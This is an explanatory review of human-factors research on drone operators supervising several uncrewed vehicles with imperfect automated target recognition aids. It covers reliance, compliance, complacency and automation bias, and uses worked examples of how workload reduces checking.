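# How task load and vehicle count affect operators' dependence on imperfect target aids

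## What the operator supervises and what dependence on an aid means

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with nobody on board. Most research on supervising several at once concerns aircraft, or drones. Early drones needed a pilot at a remote control, but autopilots and pre-programmed routes have since changed the crew's role from flying to supervising. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, connects that change with the prospect of one person running several vehicles.

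A person with four video feeds cannot watch all of them closely, so designers add a *target aid*, software that detects, labels or recommends possible targets. The main kind is automated target recognition (ATR), which searches images for objects such as vehicles and marks or names what it finds. No such aid is always right. Operators with more to do may accept the aid's output without checking it, and each extra vehicle they supervise may make this more likely. But extra vehicles do not necessarily add work, so showing that workload affects dependence on the aid does not by itself show that the number of vehicles does.

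One operator per aircraft is still the normal arrangement. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, US civil rules for small drones require a waiver for one person to fly, command or act as visual observer for two drones at once. In 2019, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave at least one operator per vehicle as the military baseline. Researchers have therefore studied operators with several drones mostly in simulators.

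### The operator's work

A simulation from the US Air Force Academy gives a fair idea of the job. In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) had each cadet supervise three or five drones for eight minutes, using two monitors. One showed a map of the drones' routes, and the other showed a queue of still images from the drones. The cadet's first priority was to click on any unidentified aircraft and type a code. The second was to accept or reject the computer's suggestions for rerouting a drone, and the third was to mark enemy tanks in the images. Occasionally a status light turned from green to yellow, and the cadet had ten seconds to click on it and copy out a string of numbers. This task stood in for the short checklists a supervisor might have to run. Throughout, the cadet also kept count of the symbols on the map for a memory test at the end.

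Operators also answer messages and steer cameras. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) simulated these tasks with a single drone. Student pilots received coordinates and a question in a message box, flew to the location, circled it, and used the camera to find the answer, such as which weapons were on the south side of a building. They searched for small camouflaged targets along the way and monitored the aircraft's system gauges throughout. An audible alarm helped them monitor the gauges. It classified events as normal or abnormal, much as a target aid classifies objects, and could fail in the same two ways, by missing a problem or giving a false alarm.

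An operator with several drones must also keep shifting attention between them. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, describes how operators alternate between single drones and the whole mission. Many control stations spread the camera feeds, vehicle data and map over separate panels.

*Checking* means inspecting the underlying image or data before deciding, while *accepting* means approving the aid's output, with or without a check. In the rerouting task, the cadets were instructed to accept every suggested route unless it ran through a threat ring or crossed another drone's path. The computer would log the same acceptance whether a cadet had first checked the route by tracing it on the map or had simply pressed the button.

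Rerouting in that simulation used *management by consent*, in which nothing happened until the cadet approved. Under *management by exception*, the system acts unless the operator objects, usually within a time limit. An operator who is busy with something else then accepts the advice by doing nothing, so a record of few objections may mean that the advice was good or that the operator didn't check it.

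### Hits, misses and false alarms

An alert to a real target is a hit, a failure to alert to one is a miss, and an alert to something harmless is a false alarm. Misses and false alarms are the two forms of *aid failure*. Designers trade one against the other when they choose how much evidence the software needs before it alerts. A lower threshold catches more targets but produces more false alarms. Wickens and colleagues note that designers of alerting systems have generally chosen low thresholds, so false alarms outnumber misses in most of these systems.

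*Reliability* is the share of cases in which the aid is right, and a single figure for it can mislead badly. Suppose that an aid is right about 90% of targets and about 90% of non-targets, and that 1 object in 20 is a target. Over 1,000 objects it produces these results:

| | Aid alerts | Aid stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 45 hits | 5 misses | 50 |
| Not a target | 95 false alarms | 855 correct silences | 950 |
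| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alerts point to a target. In the form of Bayes' theorem:

P(target | alert) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

So an operator who treats every alert from this "90% reliable" aid as a target will be wrong about two times in three. When the aid doesn't alert, it is right in 855 of 860 cases, or 99.4%, but the five targets it misses are a tenth of all the targets. Software that never alerted would be right about 95% of these objects, a higher share than the aid gets right, even though it would find no targets.

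The 32% figure depends on how rare targets are. If half the objects were targets, the same aid would be right in 90% of its alerts. Targets are often much more common in laboratory tasks than they would be on a surveillance flight, so the same software's alerts are more likely to be right in the laboratory.

A single reliability figure also doesn't show whether an aid tends to miss failures or give false alerts. Wickens and colleagues gave each of two groups of pilots an alarm that they described as 60% reliable. Over ten equipment failures, one alarm gave three false alerts and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alert and missed three. The 60% comes from counting four errors against ten failures in each case. But the first alarm caught nine of the ten failures and was right in nine of its twelve alerts, while the second caught seven and was right in seven of its eight alerts,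 so a pilot would have good reason to treat them differently.

### Dependence on alerts and dependence on silence

*Dependence* means acting on the aid's output, or lack of output, without checking it independently. The term does not imply fault, since dependence can be the operator's best policy when the aid is good enough and time is short.

The most useful division of dependence comes from the study of warning systems. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer separated two responses to a warning device. *Compliance* is dependence on the aid's alerts. For example, the aid marks a truck beside a bridge, and the operator reports a target without zooming in. *Reliance* is dependence on the absence of alerts, as when the aid has marked nothing along a stretch of road, so the operator leaves that feed alone and answers a message. Some drone simulation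 studies use "reliance" for any agreement with the aid, which mixes the two. Wickens and colleagues count how fast a pilot turns to the gauges after an alarm as compliance, although a quick glance may be the start of a check on the alarm.

The distinction between compliance and reliance matters because compliance should depend on how often the aid's alerts are right, while reliance should depend on how often its silence is right. In the 1-in-20 example, alerts are right 32% of the time and silence is right 99.4% of the time, so the operator has weak grounds for compliance and strong grounds for reliance.

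People do not keep reliance and compliance as separate as this reasoning implies. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, first suggested the distinction, and its student participants kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested the distinction directly in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012). Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and decided whether a 3 was present. Two seconds before each image, a red cue signaled a target or a green cue signaled none. For some groups, the experimenters varied how often the green cue was right (75% or 95%) and kept the red cue at 90%. For others, they varied the red cue and kept the green cue constant.

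As the theory predicts, students' compliance with red cues did not depend on how accurate the green cues were. Their reliance on green cues, however, did depend on the accuracy of the red ones. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, students gave no measurable weight to the green cues, although these were right 90% of the time. When red cues were right 95% of the time, students did use the green ones. It seems that false alarms can reduce an operator's trust in an aid's silence as well as in its alerts. The experiment used an explicit green signal where most drone aids would show nothing, so the result may not carry over to them exactly.

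### Complacency and automation bias

Reliance and compliance describe what an operator does. *Complacency* and *automation bias* are closer to verdicts on it.

Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find broad agreement on three parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, checks it less often than some standard requires, and therefore fails in some way, such as by responding late or not at all. For example, an operator is told to look at each drone's feed once a minute. Busy with messages about one drone, he checks another's feed only every five minutes and relies on the aid the rest of the time. A truck crosses that feed between his checks, and both he and the aid miss it.

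The third part has drawn objections. If complacency exists only where an error has occurred, the definition includes the outcome that complacency is supposed to explain. An operator who neglects the feed on a day without trucks would not count as complacent, because there was nothing to miss. Merritt and colleagues report an alternative, which is to compare actual monitoring with an optimal rate. This avoids the circularity, but someone must decide what the optimal rate is, and looking seldom may be rational when the aid is very reliable and other tasks are pressing. The three-part definition is more practical for reading experiments, since most of them record missed failures and slow responses, but it does not explain why complacency occurs. The usual explanation is that operators shift their attention to the tasks they must do by hand.

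Automation bias means using the aid's output in place of one's own search and weighing of information. For example, an operator might confirm an aid's labelling of a tractor as an armoured vehicle even though the plough behind it is plainly visible in the image. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. This distinction is convenient, but many researchers also count a target overlooked because the aid was silent as automation bias, and policy writing uses the term even more broadly. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which would cover nearly everything in this section.

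### Task load, workload and vehicle count

*Vehicle count* is the number of vehicles that one operator supervises. *Task load* is how much that operator has to do, which depends on the number of tasks, the number of events per minute, and the time available for each. *Workload* is the effort that a given task load requires of a particular person.

Vehicle count and task load can move in opposite directions. If four drones over empty country each send one image to judge every ten minutes, and each image takes 20 seconds, the operator has 8 minutes of image work an hour. Two drones over a town that each send an image every minute create 40 minutes of work. Adding vehicles also means more switching between views and more chances that two events arrive together, but how much this matters depends on what the vehicles require of the operator. Engineers take this into account when they try to estimate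 how many drones one person can handle. One measure, fan-out, uses activity time, which is roughly how long a drone works usefully by itself, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend on it.

Experimenters control task load but not the workload that participants experience. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a multi-drone experiment whose participants reported relatively low workload. For the follow-on, the researchers raised the task load by making some tasks more frequent and others mentally harder. Only participants' ratings or performance could show whether this also raised workload. The common scale for rating workload is, confusingly, called the NASA Task Load Index. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) used it and found higher workload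 when people monitored aerial vehicles than when they monitored ground vehicles, so the kind of vehicle can matter as well as the number.

The source of the load also matters. The aided task may itself be hard, as when an image is murky, or the operator may have too many other things to do, such as handling messages. A murky image makes the operator's own check less useful, so depending on the aid may be quite sensible. Extra messages don't make the image harder to read, so an operator who checked it would still catch the aid's error.

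### Why acceptance alone proves little

A 95% acceptance rate doesn't show that operators have stopped thinking, because they are supposed to accept an aid's correct recommendations. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right. An operator who checks everything perfectly will accept 95, and one who never checks will accept all 100, so their acceptance rates differ by only five points. That difference comes entirely from the five wrong recommendations. A rise in acceptance under heavier load is also ambiguous, because the operator may have been wrongly rejecting good advice before.

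The digit experiment shows that this can happen. In all four groups, students who had both the image and the cue told targets from non-targets less well than the cue alone would have, and they would have scored better by accepting the cue's advice more often.

Operators' behaviour when the aid fails therefore separates justified from unjustified dependence. The relevant measures are how often they accept wrong advice and how often they overlook a target that the aid missed. These rates need to be compared with performance on the same task done unaided, as Wiczorek and colleagues argue for compliance and reliance, because someone who confirms a wrong label on a blurred image might have made the same mistake without the label. A good aid seldom fails, so it gives experimenters few failures to study. They can get more by using a worse aid, such as the 60% alarms in the flight simulation, but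 people may treat an obviously poor aid differently from one that is nearly always right.

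## Why more work should turn checking into accepting

The best-known explanation of complacency is based on attention. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that operators with several tasks shift attention from the automated one to those they must do by hand. If a drone supervisor ignores a camera feed, the aid still searches it, but nobody answers an ignored message. The aided task is therefore the obvious one to neglect, and the temptation to neglect it grows with the amount of manual work. Operators can do this without deliberately deciding to.

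This account predicts little complacency in someone who has only the aid to watch. Parasuraman's 1993 experiment with Molloy and Singh had already supported this prediction, since participants missed many more automation failures when they also had two manual tasks. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 paper on teams of people and software agents, cites research suggesting that operators may neglect their agents during peaks of unrelated work, as one would expect if competing tasks cause complacency.

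Parasuraman and Manzey call their model integrated because it treats complacency and automation bias as results of the same shift of attention. The size of the shift depends on the aid, especially how reliable it is and whether that reliability stays constant, and on the person's attitudes, current state and other tasks. An operator may never open the image, or may open it without taking it in. In the second case, a click log would record a check even though the operator went on to confirm a wrong label.

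Experience then reinforces the shift. Skipping a check usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right, and each uneventful skip makes the next one seem safer. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this to "learned carelessness". When operators notice the aid fail, they trust it less and start paying attention again. But a good aid seldom fails, and an operator who has stopped looking will miss some of the failures.

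The model includes influences without quantifying them, so it doesn't predict how much work is too much or how much monitoring would have been enough. Researchers still dispute the second question. The model may also be more complex than necessary, since an operator with more images than time must skip some, whatever their attitude to the aid.

### A time budget

An example with invented numbers shows how much lack of time alone could reduce checking. Each vehicle sends the operator 1.5 recommended target labels a minute to approve. A full check takes 12 seconds, including the decision, while accepting without a check takes 3. Other duties fill 20 seconds of every minute, which leaves 40 for handling recommendations.

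Suppose that *n* recommendations arrive each minute and the operator checks a share *p* of them, accepting the rest unchecked. The work fills the available time when

12*pn* + 3(1 − *p*)*n* = 40, so *p* = (40/*n* − 3)/9,

with *p* capped at 1. Suppose also that the aid is wrong in 10% of its recommendations, that a check catches 95% of these errors, and that the operator never rejects a correct recommendation.

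| Vehicles | Recommendations per minute | Share checked | Aid's errors per hour | Errors accepted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100% | 18 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 65% | 27 | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 41% | 36 | 22 |
| 6 | 9 | 16% | 54 | 46 |
| 8 | 12 | 4% | 72 | 69 |

At nine vehicles, even accepting everything unchecked would take 40.5 seconds a minute, so the work no longer fits.

Going from two vehicles to four doubles the aid's errors, but the operator accepts about 25 times as many. If an operator could check everything at four vehicles, they would accept only 1.8 errors an hour, so nearly all of the increase comes from skipped checks. The overall acceptance rate changes much less, from 90.5% at two vehicles to 96% at four and 98.5% at six.

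In this calculation, vehicle count matters only because more vehicles bring more recommendations, so the time budget gives no reason to expect an effect from vehicles that add no work. An operator with the original two vehicles and only 20 free seconds a minute would check 41% of recommendations, the same share as an operator with four vehicles and 40 free seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the operator picks recommendations to check at random. A sensible operator would start with the doubtful ones. If the 41% checked at four vehicles contained 80% of the aid's errors, the operator would accept about 9 errors an hour instead of 22. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this kind of selective checking mathematically for people reviewing AI-written drafts. The reviewer sees a signal of how likely a draft is to contain an error, and reviews it if the risk justifies the time. As the queue lengthens,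 each minute of review delays more work, so the reviewer requires a higher risk before reviewing a draft, and review effort falls at every level of perceived risk.

*Queue & AI* pays particular attention to settings where risky drafts become more common just as the queue grows. A drone operator might face the same combination over a cluttered town, where the aid marks more objects and gets more of them wrong. The operator would then raise the threshold for checking just when the aid is making more mistakes. The paper derives this result from assumptions about a reviewer who weighs the pros and cons of checking, so it shows that skipping checks can be a reasonable response to congestion, but not that drone operators behave this way.

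### Letting work wait, dropping tasks or ignoring the aid

An operator could also keep checking to the same standard and leave some recommendations unhandled. If each check takes 12 seconds and the operator has 40 seconds of each minute for checking, they can make 3.3 checks a minute. When four vehicles together send six recommendations a minute, about 44% go unhandled, or 160 an hour, but the operator accepts only one error an hour among those checked.

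The design determines what happens to those 160 recommendations. Under management by consent, they wait or lapse, and the mission loses some genuine targets. Under management by exception, the system acts on all of them, including about 16 wrong ones. The careful operator then lets through 17 errors an hour, close to the 22 let through by the operator who skipped checks.

Recommendations can also go out of date while they wait. The queue in this example grows by 2.7 recommendations a minute, so after ten minutes a new one would wait eight minutes, by which time a moving truck could be miles away. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) works out how long an operator should spend on each yes-or-no decision when the tasks still waiting, such as camera feeds, are losing value. An operator could therefore also check everything more quickly, an option the time budget leaves out.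 With six recommendations in 40 seconds, each would get 6.7 seconds. Whether that is better than checking some fully and accepting the others depends on how much of an error the operator can see in the first few seconds. If finding the object in the image takes eight seconds, a 6.7-second check would end too soon to help.

The operator could also take time from other duties. With three vehicles, full checking needs 54 seconds a minute, which the operator can manage by giving up 14 of the 20 seconds meant for messages and similar duties. With four vehicles, it needs 72 seconds, so even dropping all other duties would not free enough time. Priorities affect which task operators drop first. Tank images ranked third among the Air Force Academy cadets' priorities, so an overloaded cadet who followed instructions would have dropped the images.

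Engineers have built this kind of task shedding into their models. In *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016), an operator with several drones receives requests to say whether a target lies inside a marked region. The operator is more likely to ignore a request after receiving many in the last few time steps, and the paper calculates when the display should send them. The paper assumes this behaviour without testing it, but the assumption is the opposite of automatic acceptance because a busy operator gives no answer.

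An aid can also take effort to use, and a busy operator may stop using it. In the earlier example with one target in 20 objects, 95 of the aid's 140 alerts were for harmless objects. Checking every alert at 12 seconds each would take 28 minutes, 19 of them spent on harmless objects. Someone short of time might reasonably ignore the alerts and search the most important feed unaided, in which case dependence would fall as work increased.

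The best-known finding on disuse, the neglect of a useful aid, concerns trust rather than effort. According to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, Dzindolet and colleagues found that people inclined to trust an unfamiliar aid came to underuse it with experience, even when it outperformed them. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated the disuse. These results make it plausible that people would abandon a good aid, but they don't show that a heavier load would make them do so.

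These responses have different effects that an experiment can measure. Queueing causes delays, and task shedding leads to unanswered messages or missed gauges. Disuse lowers acceptance of both right and wrong advice. If operators are skipping checks, they should approve a larger share of the aid's wrong recommendations. Operators may also do several of these things at once.

### Waiting vehicles and operator capacity

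Research on how many vehicles one person can handle has concentrated on delay. Its basic measure is fan-out, which for similar, independent vehicles is:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below a threshold, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. If a drone runs well for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, the operator can serve five others while it runs, so the fan-out is six vehicles.

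That result requires the operator to turn to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that vehicles often wait, and they add a wait time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

An average wait of 2 minutes lowers the fan-out in the example from 6 to 3.5. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. It also waits while the operator works out and enters a solution, but the formula already counts that as interaction time.

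Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulated mission against enemy air defences. Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four drones in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required new plans and one with 13. Three people used each of four versions of a scheduling aid. The simplest showed a table of times, and the second showed the times on a graphical timeline. The third added warnings of upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. The fourth did not recommend schedule changes, but it armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

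Waits were longest when the operator had not noticed a problem, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue and 82 for interactions. In the busier session, unnoticed problems made up 72% of waiting time. Including waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the aid, and it fell by 36% even with the version that acted by itself.

A time budget doesn't easily explain these unnoticed problems. Cummings and Mitchell counted this kind of wait only when the operator was doing no other task, so the operator had time to help the vehicle but didn't realise it needed help. Yet the waits were longer in the session with more replanning. Heavier work seems to have left operators less aware of their vehicles' state even when they were not busy, which fits the attention account better. With three people per version, though, the differences between aids are only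 suggestive.

Under heavy replanning, users of the version that recommended schedule changes unexpectedly had significantly longer queues than users of the version that acted by itself, and about as much queueing as people with the plain table. They had become absorbed in removing the busy periods that the computer predicted. Following a recommendation sometimes created a new conflict elsewhere in the schedule, which gave them something else to fix. This aid did take effort to use, but its users responded by giving it too much attention instead of ignoring it.

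Interaction time may change as vehicles are added, which the formula doesn't allow for. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, examined this with twelve people who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze in eight-minute sessions. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map, a stand-in for identifying something in a video image. Average interaction time was only 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. As robots were added, the time they spent without attention rose sharply, and operators got worse at choosing which robot to help next. Operators also left more robots in the maze at the end when they had six or eight.

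The task offered operators no answer to accept, so they had to find the city themselves if they wanted the object. Because they couldn't accept an answer without checking it, this result gives less support than it first seems to for the prediction that operators keep their standard of work and let vehicles wait. The experiment does show that neglect time depends partly on the operator, since people with few robots interrupted them to adjust their routes, while those with many left them alone until they arrived. This makes capacity formulas unreliable. Performance was best with four to six robots, and none of the four methods that Crandall and Cummings tried predicted this consistently from measurements at different team sizes.

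A more serious problem with applying fan-out to target aids is that the original formula counts the time saved by not checking as extra capacity. Suppose a drone sends one recommendation every 40 seconds to an operator with no other duties. If the operator spends 12 seconds checking each one, the formula gives a fan-out of about 3. If the operator accepts each one in 3 seconds without looking, it gives about 13. A designer who measured interaction times from careless operators would therefore conclude that those operators could take on more vehicles. A capacity estimate needs a minimum standard of decision quality as well as a measure of time.

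Capacity research also suggests that the illustration in the previous section is optimistic. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance suffered significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time, or 42 seconds of each minute. If other duties take 20 of those seconds, 22 remain for recommendations, and an operator with two vehicles could check 48% of them instead of all. The 70% figure is a rule of thumb about general performance, not a measured point at which people stop checking, but it suggests that checking could decline well before the operator runs out of time.

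### When busy operators stop learning about the aid

An operator who skips checks needs some idea of how often the aid is right, and a heavy load may also make that harder to judge. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, compared several models of how people form this judgement, using data from 240 students who classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

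The simplest learning rule in the comparison moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

The result is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α is the learning rate. The model that did best overall runs this rule twice, with a slow rate and a fast one. It uses the slow estimate unless the two estimates differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the adviser's reliability has suddenly changed.

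Suppose someone starts out believing an aid is 95% reliable. With learning rates of 0.03 and 0.38 and a threshold of 0.35, the averages for one group of students, a single error lowers the estimate only to 92%. After a second error in a row, the fast estimate takes over and the figure drops to 37%. On this model, people can react quickly to a failing aid if they are keeping track of its results.

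Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators with more work may fall back on their earlier judgement of the aid, "essentially pausing learning", to save the effort of tracking it. An operator who got to know the aid on a quiet, clear morning would then apply the morning's estimate in the afternoon, when haze had made the aid much worse. The idea is plausible but untested, because the students had only one task to do. It could also lead to too little dependence, since someone whose last estimate was low would go on distrusting an aid that had since improved.

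The ship classifiers learned the right answer every time, even when they had not looked carefully, but a drone operator may learn of the aid's error only by checking. In the time-budget example, an operator with six vehicles finds an error in just 1.5% of recommendations, because most go unchecked. If the operator counts every uneventful acceptance as a success, the aid seems 98.5% reliable, although it is still right only 90% of the time. With two vehicles, the same method would give 90.5%. The heavier load therefore makes the aid look more reliable, which illustrates Parasuraman and Manzey's point about uneventful experience. An operator could avoid the mistake by counting only checked cases, but a busy person may stop keeping track of them.

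Some researchers give trust a larger role, supposing that people trust automation more when their work gets harder. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 paper on automated help in fast-changing situations, cites evidence that trust rises with task difficulty, but notes that it was not yet known whether this led to overreliance under high load. A 2025 study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, gives some reason to doubt this explanation. Participants were less likely to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed when their workload was above their own average (by a factor of 1.75 for each unit on the scale), but more likely to resolve them when their trust was above their own average (by a factor of 1.36).

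The trust correlation is the opposite of what we would expect if workload did harm by raising trust. Because these are correlations, people may have trusted the automation more when they were coping well. The workload result fits both a shift of attention and a lack of time. Telling them apart requires experiments that vary the competing work while leaving enough time to check.

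## Laboratory tests of monitoring with one task and with several

The first experiment to measure how complacency harms performance is still the best known. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting marker on target and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel tanks at the right level. Software monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions, but participants had to notice and respond to any it missed. Most later experiments have used the same three tasks, which are part of a NASA program called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB).

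Reliability here meant the percentage of malfunctions that the software caught. It stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. The software caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) at the high level and 9 of every 16 (56.25%) at the low level. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed, so the experiment measured reliance.

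Participants whose software had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose software varied in reliability caught 82%. The difference took about 20 minutes to appear. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught nearly every malfunction, whether or not the software's reliability changed.

The participants who caught 82% of the malfunctions had the same three tasks as those who caught 33%, so the manual work must have left enough time to catch most malfunctions. People with an aid of constant reliability either looked less often or took in less of what they saw, which favours the attention account over a simple lack of time. This reasoning would fail if the 82% group had monitored the gauges well only by flying badly. Singh and colleagues (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, repeated the comparison between constant and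 changing reliability and found no sign of such a trade-off.

The 1993 results also mean that a heavier load caused little neglect unless the aid was predictable, as a designer would normally want it to be.

### Changing the aid to keep people alert

If an aid whose reliability changes keeps people alert, designers could in principle vary it on purpose, but this would leave people more malfunctions to find. As a rough calculation, suppose the 33% figure held for the constant software at the high level. Out of 100 malfunctions, the software would catch about 88 and the person 4 of the other 12, for a total of 92. The alternating software would catch about 72 and the person about 23 of the other 28, for a total of 95. The person would have to find nearly six times as many malfunctions to raise the total by about three, and would soon lose that gain if they tired or became busier.

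Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried a milder remedy in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. They gave the gauge task back to participants for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, and participants caught more of the software's misses after it took over again. A drone operator could similarly search one feed unaided for a while, but an operator who needs the aid because of overload has little time to practice without it.

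The learning model of Strickland and colleagues suggests why variation might help. In that model, people quickly revise their estimate of an aid's reliability when that reliability suddenly changes, but have little to revise when it stays low. This would explain why people monitored the software badly even when its reliability was constantly low and it made many errors.

### One simple task and a single failure

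Thackray and Touchstone had looked for complacency a few years earlier and found little. In *Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task With and Without Computer Aiding* (1989), participants watched a simulated radar display for two hours, looking for aircraft that might collide. Some had an aid that pointed them out but failed twice, once early in the session and once late. People with the aid were slower to respond to the early failure but not to the late one.

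This fits the attention account, since nothing competed with the radar display for attention. But the early failure may have warned participants not to depend on the aid. If so, their good response to the late failure is weak evidence about load. Repeated failures cause the same problem in most monitoring experiments. Even at its high level, the 1993 software missed a malfunction every few minutes, so participants were frequently reminded that it was imperfect, unlike an operator whose aid has worked all week.

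Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, therefore let the software fail only once. About half of the participants with three tasks caught the failure, compared with most of those who had only the gauges to watch. Because each person supplied only one success or one miss, the results can be used to compare groups but not to identify which individuals were complacent. Someone who missed the failure may have been neglecting the gauges, or may have looked at the fuel tanks at the wrong moment.

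More reliable aids generally seem to make monitoring worse. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, found that people caught fewer failures as reliability increased and when the display took more effort to monitor. *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018) also reports that monitoring in the MATB got worse as reliability increased, and that trust had little effect. Experiments with aids that are often wrong may therefore underestimate how much people would miss with a reliable one.

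In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 participants monitored three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two errors, a miss and a false alarm. Only 34% of participants correctly identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm. A false alarm draws attention to what needs checking, whereas catching a miss requires the operator to inspect a feed the automation hasn't flagged. Because everyone watched three feeds, these figures don't show how many people would have caught the miss with only one.

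### Pilots and air traffic controllers

Most participants in these experiments were students or other people with no experience of the work. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that experts also become complacent and that simple practice doesn't cure it. Galster and Parasuraman (2001), for instance, found evidence of complacency in general aviation pilots who were qualified to fly on instruments.

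In the most informative test of experts, reported in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave air traffic controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked, controllers detected conflicts better than they did unaided, but when it failed to warn them of a conflict, they did worse, so the difficulty of the conflict alone can't explain the misses.

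Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often than those who caught it. They had apparently relied on the aid instead, as the attention account predicts, and so lacked the information they needed to use their skill.

### Looking without seeing

People also miss failures that are in front of their eyes, so infrequent looking can't be the whole explanation. In the early experiments, the manual tasks were in the centre of the screen and the automated gauges were at the edge. To test whether this placement explained the missed failures, Singh and colleagues moved the gauges to the centre, but people with constant software still monitored them poorly.

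Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, laid the gauges over the tracking display. Participants had to look there to keep the marker on target, but they still missed automation failures.

This is some of the best evidence that lack of time is not the only cause of missed failures. When the gauges are at the edge, a busy person might reasonably decide not to check them, because each check takes the eyes away from the tracking task. Superimposing the gauges on the task removes that reason. Reading a gauge still takes some mental effort, so lack of time may have contributed, but less than when the gauges were at the edge.

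For a target aid, the equivalent would be an operator who steers a camera to keep a road in view and fails to notice a truck on it that the aid hasn't marked. Placing the aid's marks on the video the operator already watches might save time but not prompt the operator to search the rest of the picture.

### Monitoring several automated displays

The gauge experiments gave people one automated task alongside manual ones. An operator with several drones has several automated displays, whose aids may not be equally reliable. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) tested a setup closer to this in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*. Their 96 participants monitored three automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%, and each participant worked under both low and high workload.

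Participants caught fewer automation failures under high workload. They overlooked misses, in which the automation gave no alert when it should have, about 2.5 times as often as false alarms.

More surprisingly, the eye tracking showed that participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays throughout the experiment. If each display had handled 100 cases, the 70% aid would have made 30 errors and the 95% aid 5, so a person looking for errors should have spent more time on the 70% aid. Participants also detected failures about equally well at all three levels of reliability. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, in which people form one judgement of the whole system instead of one for each part.

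That interpretation would also explain why reliability mattered less here than in Bailey and Scerbo's work. People who judge three aids together can't adjust well to any one of them. An operator might give a drone over a hazy town no more attention than one over open desert, even though the aid for the hazy town was making far more mistakes. But participants may have divided their attention equally because that rule was easy to follow, so the gaze data don't establish how much they trusted each display.

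### Harder manual work, gaze and trust

When an experiment compares one task with three, several things differ at once, including the number of displays and the number of goals to remember. A cleaner method keeps the tasks the same and makes one harder. In *Automation trust and attention allocation in multitasking workspace*, Karpinsky, Chancey and colleagues (2018) had people do the tracking task by hand while a warning system helped them monitor the gauges. When tracking was harder, participants looked less at the gauges, as the attention account predicts.

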